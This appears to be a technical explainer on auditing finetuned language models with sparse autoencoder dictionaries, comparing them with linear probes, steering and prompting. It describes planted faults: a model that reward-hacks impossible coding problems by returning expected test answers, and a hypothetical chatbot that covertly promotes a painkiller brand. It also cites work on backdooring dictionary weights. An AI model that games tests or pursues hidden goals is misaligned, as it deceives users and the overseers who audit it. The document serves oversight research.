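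This example is weaker evidence than it looks. If the tool made no difference, a gain this large would still occur by chance in slightly under 1% of such comparisons, and there were 56 models in which it could have occurred. The model is also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to tune their tools, including the cutoff for discarding tokens.

The same study also reports a failure, on a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The dictionary had a relevant latent, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", and the tool listed it, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. In terms of the equation above, the latent existed and was active, but the agents couldn't turn it into the right hypothesis. In their web summary,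 Sheshadri and colleagues note that an SAE returns a long list of latents, and an agent has to decide which are relevant without knowing what it is looking for.

The benchmark tests only one general dictionary at one layer, so it can't show whether a narrow or adapted dictionary would have done better. The agent also saw only the most active latents, and a list of the latents that became more active after finetuning may be more useful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after finetuning and identified the subject of the finetuning data much better than prompting did. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

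### Detecting a fault that the auditor can already describe

Once an auditor has a hypothesis and some labelled examples, a dictionary has a strong competitor in the linear probe. This is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries,

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and gives a positive answer if the score is above zero. A latent in a JumpReLU dictionary also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but the SAE learns its weights without labels, while the probe learns them from examples of the fault. On text like its training examples, a well-trained probe should therefore do at least as well as any single latent. A latent's best hope of an advantage is on unfamiliar text, where the probe may have learned an accidental feature of its examples.

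In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained detectors on some kinds of prompt and tested them on others. Even on the new kinds, the SAE-based detectors did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. These results and parallel work led the team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

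*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result for many classification datasets. SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a combination of those methods did not consistently improve performance. SAEs also seemed useful for finding accidental correlations and mislabelled data, but the researchers later got similar results without them.

Heindrich and colleagues studied one abstract concept, whether a question is answerable from the information given. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, to search for this concept in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents, made for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. The best single latents at layer 31 reached about 0.8 accuracy on other SQuAD questions, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe.

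They then tested both on four other datasets:

| Dataset | An unanswerable case | Best SQuAD latents, layer 31 | SQuAD probe, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | A passage that doesn't contain the answer | A few match the probe | Does well |
| Equations | An equation with an undefined variable | Several do well | Does well |
| Celebrities | The age of a person who isn't famous | A few do well | Does badly |
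| BoolQ | A yes/no question paired with the wrong passage | Do badly | Varies |

Neither method was reliable on unfamiliar text. Layer 20 contained good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the SQuAD search had not selected them. Combining several latents improved the results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

If an auditor can't find a latent for a concept, the cause may be the search rather than the dictionary. A search for a "deception" latent that uses only examples of false product claims may select a latent for advertising and miss a better one for deception. Using examples from several unrelated sources reduces this risk. Format matters too. Heindrich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bricken and colleagues on detecting questions about biological weapons, in which classifiers built on latents were competitive but brittle. A mismatch in format between the SAE's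 training text and the classifier's could be enough to make them worse.

All of these comparisons require existing labelled examples. They are good evidence against using a dictionary to monitor for a known fault, but weaker evidence about whether one can help find an unknown fault, since a probe can't be trained to detect a fault that hasn't been identified.

### Steering as a check on labels

Steering lets an auditor test a latent's label. If raising a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label describes both the text that activates the latent and the latent's effect. Wu and colleagues' negative result on steering comes from AxBench, a benchmark they introduced in 2025.

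In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the latents' labels were a large part of the problem. They labeled latents with the topic tags that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, rather than with descriptions written by a language model. For each latent-tag pair, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. They kept the 50 best pairs per forum, excluding rare tags and latents with little direct effect on the model's output. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents, using Gemma Scope dictionaries at layers 17 and 32.

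AxBench rates each reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and takes the harmonic mean:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{fluency}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{concept}}}$$

A reply that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall rating of 1.5, and a zero on any part makes the overall rating zero. On several forums, the selected latents came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that finetunes a model by training small additional matrices. Prompting scored higher than both. On the concept rating alone, the latents scored nearly as high as prompting, which suggests that the labels were mostly right.

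The comparison with LoRA is indirect, because the LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues used one for all. The result is therefore a partial reply, showing that selected latents can steer well, but the selection required labelled data and kept only the best matches.

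For an audit, the most useful finding is that latents chosen only for how well they matched a tag were surprisingly good at steering the model towards that tag's topic. This gives some reason to trust a label based on labelled text, but less reason to trust the automatic label that comes with a release. Prompting is a better way to make a model write about a topic such as baseball, but it doesn't test what a latent represents.

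### Using a base-model dictionary on a finetuned model

Most released dictionaries are for base models, while most audits examine finetuned models. Researchers often reuse the base dictionary, and they commonly cite a 2024 post by Kissane and colleagues, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, to support this. The transfer can fail because finetuning has created directions that the dictionary lacks, or because an old latent now responds to different text.

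Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed test on reward models in *SteerRM*. A reward model scores each reply, and developers use these scores to train chat models, so its biases can spread to those models. The researchers applied Llama Scope, whose dictionaries come from the base Llama 3.1 8B, to six reward models that other groups had built from that model or its instruction-tuned version.

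The dictionaries reconstructed the reward models' activations well from layer 0 to layer 9. About 34 to 50 latents were active, and replacing the activations with their reconstructions changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. After layer 9, the error grew by orders of magnitude, the number of active latents jumped erratically, and the effect on the reward varied widely. Sun and colleagues suggest that early layers still process text much as the base model does, and that reward training has changed the later layers. Raw squared error, the measure used here, tends to rise with depth in any model because activations get larger. This rise can't explain the erratic number of latents, but it makes the break at layer 9 look sharper.

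They then used the early layers to reduce a known bias toward replies with Markdown formatting, such as bold text and lists. They created 500 pairs of replies with the same content, one formatted and one plain, and looked for latents that were consistently more active on the formatted version. Most of the best candidates were in layers 1 to 3. They set the top ten to zero and tested the reward models on RM-Bench, where the task is to prefer the correct reply.

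| Pairs of replies | Average change in accuracy over six models |
|---|---|
| Hard: the wrong reply has better formatting | +7.3 points |
| Normal: both have the same formatting | −1.0 point |
| Easy: the correct reply has better formatting | −5.1 points |

Removing the latents helps where formatting misleads the model and hurts where formatting points to the right answer, as one would expect if the latents carry formatting. With Gemma Scope, the same method raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B from 39.1% to 44.8% on the hard pairs.

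Sun and colleagues conclude that the dictionary was necessary, since a simpler method reduced overall accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. That method averages the difference $d$ between formatted and plain activations and subtracts it from every activation $h$. But it subtracts the same amount whether or not a reply has any formatting, so it pushes plain replies far into unfamiliar territory. A fairer baseline would remove only the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

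$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Latents also didn't carry over perfectly between models with the same ancestor. Sun and colleagues selected latents on one reward model and removed them from the other five. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose in all five, including from 33.9% to 62.3% in one called Tulu. But Tulu's accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its average from 66.5% to 60.0%. An auditor who has examined one finetuned model should therefore repeat the tests on others with the same ancestor.

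Formatting is a surface feature of text, so a dictionary that works only in the early layers is suitable for auditing it. A tendency to mislead users is probably more visible in later layers, where the base dictionary failed on these reward models. On AuditBench, a dictionary for the original Llama model produced relevant latents at layer 50 of 80, but those models were finetuned much more lightly. How much a model differs from the one it was finetuned from probably matters more than whether it is a base or a chat model.

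Good reconstruction is not enough to show that the dictionary can reveal the fault. Suppose the original model's activation is (10, 0, 0) and finetuning changes it to (10, 0, 1). A dictionary with latents for the first two directions reconstructs 99% of the new activation's squared length, yet misses the change completely. If the original model is available, an auditor can run the same text through both models and measure how much of the change the dictionary captures. With $x$ and $x'$ for the activations before and after finetuning,

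$$\text{change explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (x' - x) - (\hat{x}' - \hat{x}) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x' - x \rVert^2}$$

In the example, this value is zero. A low value means the dictionary captures almost none of what the finetuning changed, so the auditor should adapt it or train another.

### When the developer supplies the dictionary

Some releases, such as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, come from the company that built the model. Llama Scope and the Goodfire dictionaries come from groups other than Meta, which built the Llama models.

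A model's developer is well placed to train dictionaries for an audit because it has the model, the training text and the computers. For example, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes chat versions of its dictionaries, which give auditors of Gemma 3 a much better starting point than a base dictionary alone.

A developer that releases a dictionary for its own model decides which text to train the dictionary on, which tokens to exclude and how wide to make it. If the chat data contains few conversations in which the model deceives someone, the dictionary may have no latent for deception, even if nobody intended to leave it out. A team that overlooked a fault when it trained the model may overlook it again when it chooses text for the dictionary. Outside auditors who use the same dictionary share its gaps, so their agreement that a model seems free of problems is weaker evidence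 than it appears.

An independent auditor can rely less on a released dictionary without rebuilding it. The auditor can measure the dictionary's fidelity on text the developer did not choose, or train a small dictionary at one important layer, with different text and a different seed, to see whether it contains relevant latents that the release lacks. The auditor should also write new labels for any latent that matters to the conclusion.

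An auditor can apply a dictionary to a model only if the model's weights are public or the developer grants access to its activations. Without that access, an auditor who receives only a list of active latents and their labels has to trust the developer on everything else. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) shows that published dictionary weights can also be tampered with, so auditors should confirm where a file came from before they use it.

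### A worked procedure

Suppose a company has finetuned the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B into a chatbot that advises patients. The chatbot recommends one brand of painkiller to people with back pain, but the auditor doesn't know this. The numbers below are invented to show how each decision works.

Given the AuditBench results, the auditor should start by sending the chatbot many varied prompts and use the dictionary alongside them. In this case, the prompts reveal nothing because few of them mention back pain.

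**Measure the release on the audit's own text.** The auditor collects conversations in the chatbot's exact format, covering general chat and several kinds of medical advice. For this kind of search, Google DeepMind recommends the residual-stream dictionaries of width 256K with an L0 of 30 to 60. The auditor runs the original Gemma model and the chatbot on the same text, leaves out the dominant direction, and gets these results:

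| Text | Unexplained variance, original model | Unexplained variance, chatbot | Ratio | Change explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 20% | 21% | 1.05 | 60% |
| Diet and exercise | 21% | 23% | 1.10 | 55% |
| Medication | 24% | 36% | 1.50 | 15% |

The release is usable for the first two kinds of text. On text about medication, it reconstructs the chatbot's activations much less accurately than the original model's and misses most of what changed. This already gives the auditor a lead, because the chatbot now represents something about medication in directions the dictionary doesn't cover.

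A good reconstruction score does not prove that a dictionary contains the latents an audit needs, as the experiment with artificial concepts in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also cautions that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Reconstruction scores are therefore more useful for rejecting a dictionary than for approving one.

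An auditor can search the dictionary for latents that changed by comparing how often each one is active in the two models on the same conversations. With 262,144 latents, a test that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases would flag about 262 latents by chance. Repeating the test on new conversations and keeping only the latents flagged both times would leave an average of 0.26 false alarms. This filter doesn't remove harmless differences, such as a more formal tone, so someone still has to read the texts on which the remaining latents are active.

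In this example, the remaining latents include some for product names and advertising language. The auditor now suspects that the chatbot promotes something, but doesn't know what or when.

**The auditor can adapt the release or train a narrow dictionary where the release falls short.** The release is weakest on medication, so the auditor collects more conversations about it and trains on the chatbot's activations. Adding latents to the frozen release is enough if the aim is to find what the release missed. Training a narrow dictionary from scratch also provides a check that doesn't depend on Google's weights, and takes little compute at one layer. In either case, the text should be real exchanges between patients and the chatbot, not exam questions.

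The auditor again looks for latents that are more active in the chatbot than in the original model. She then checks the best candidates in a second training run with a different seed. One of them is active when a patient mentions back pain, just before the chatbot names the brand.

To confirm the finding without the dictionary, the auditor writes 200 new questions about back pain and 200 about headaches, and sends them to both models.

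| Questions | Original model names the brand | Chatbot names the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain | 5 of 200 | 62 of 200 |
| Headaches | 6 of 200 | 8 of 200 |

The difference appears only in the chatbot and only for back pain, and anyone with access to the two models can check it. If the counts had been similar, the latent would have remained an unconfirmed lead, however convincing its label. To monitor later versions of the chatbot, the auditor can train a linear probe with these replies as labelled examples, since the evidence above favours a probe over a latent.

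**Report an empty search as weak evidence.** Suppose that, before the audit, there was a 20% chance that the chatbot had a hidden fault. If the method finds a fault in 35.5% of the models that have one, as the AuditBench agent did with chat alone, and never raises a false alarm, the chance after an empty search is

$$\frac{0.2 \times (1 - 0.355)}{0.2 \times (1 - 0.355) + 0.8} = 0.139$$

With the best AuditBench tool, at 58%, it falls to 9.5%. Real faults may be easier or harder to find than those in the benchmark. Auditors should therefore report which dictionary they searched, which layers it covers, what text they used, and where the reconstruction was poor, so that readers can judge which faults the search could have missed.
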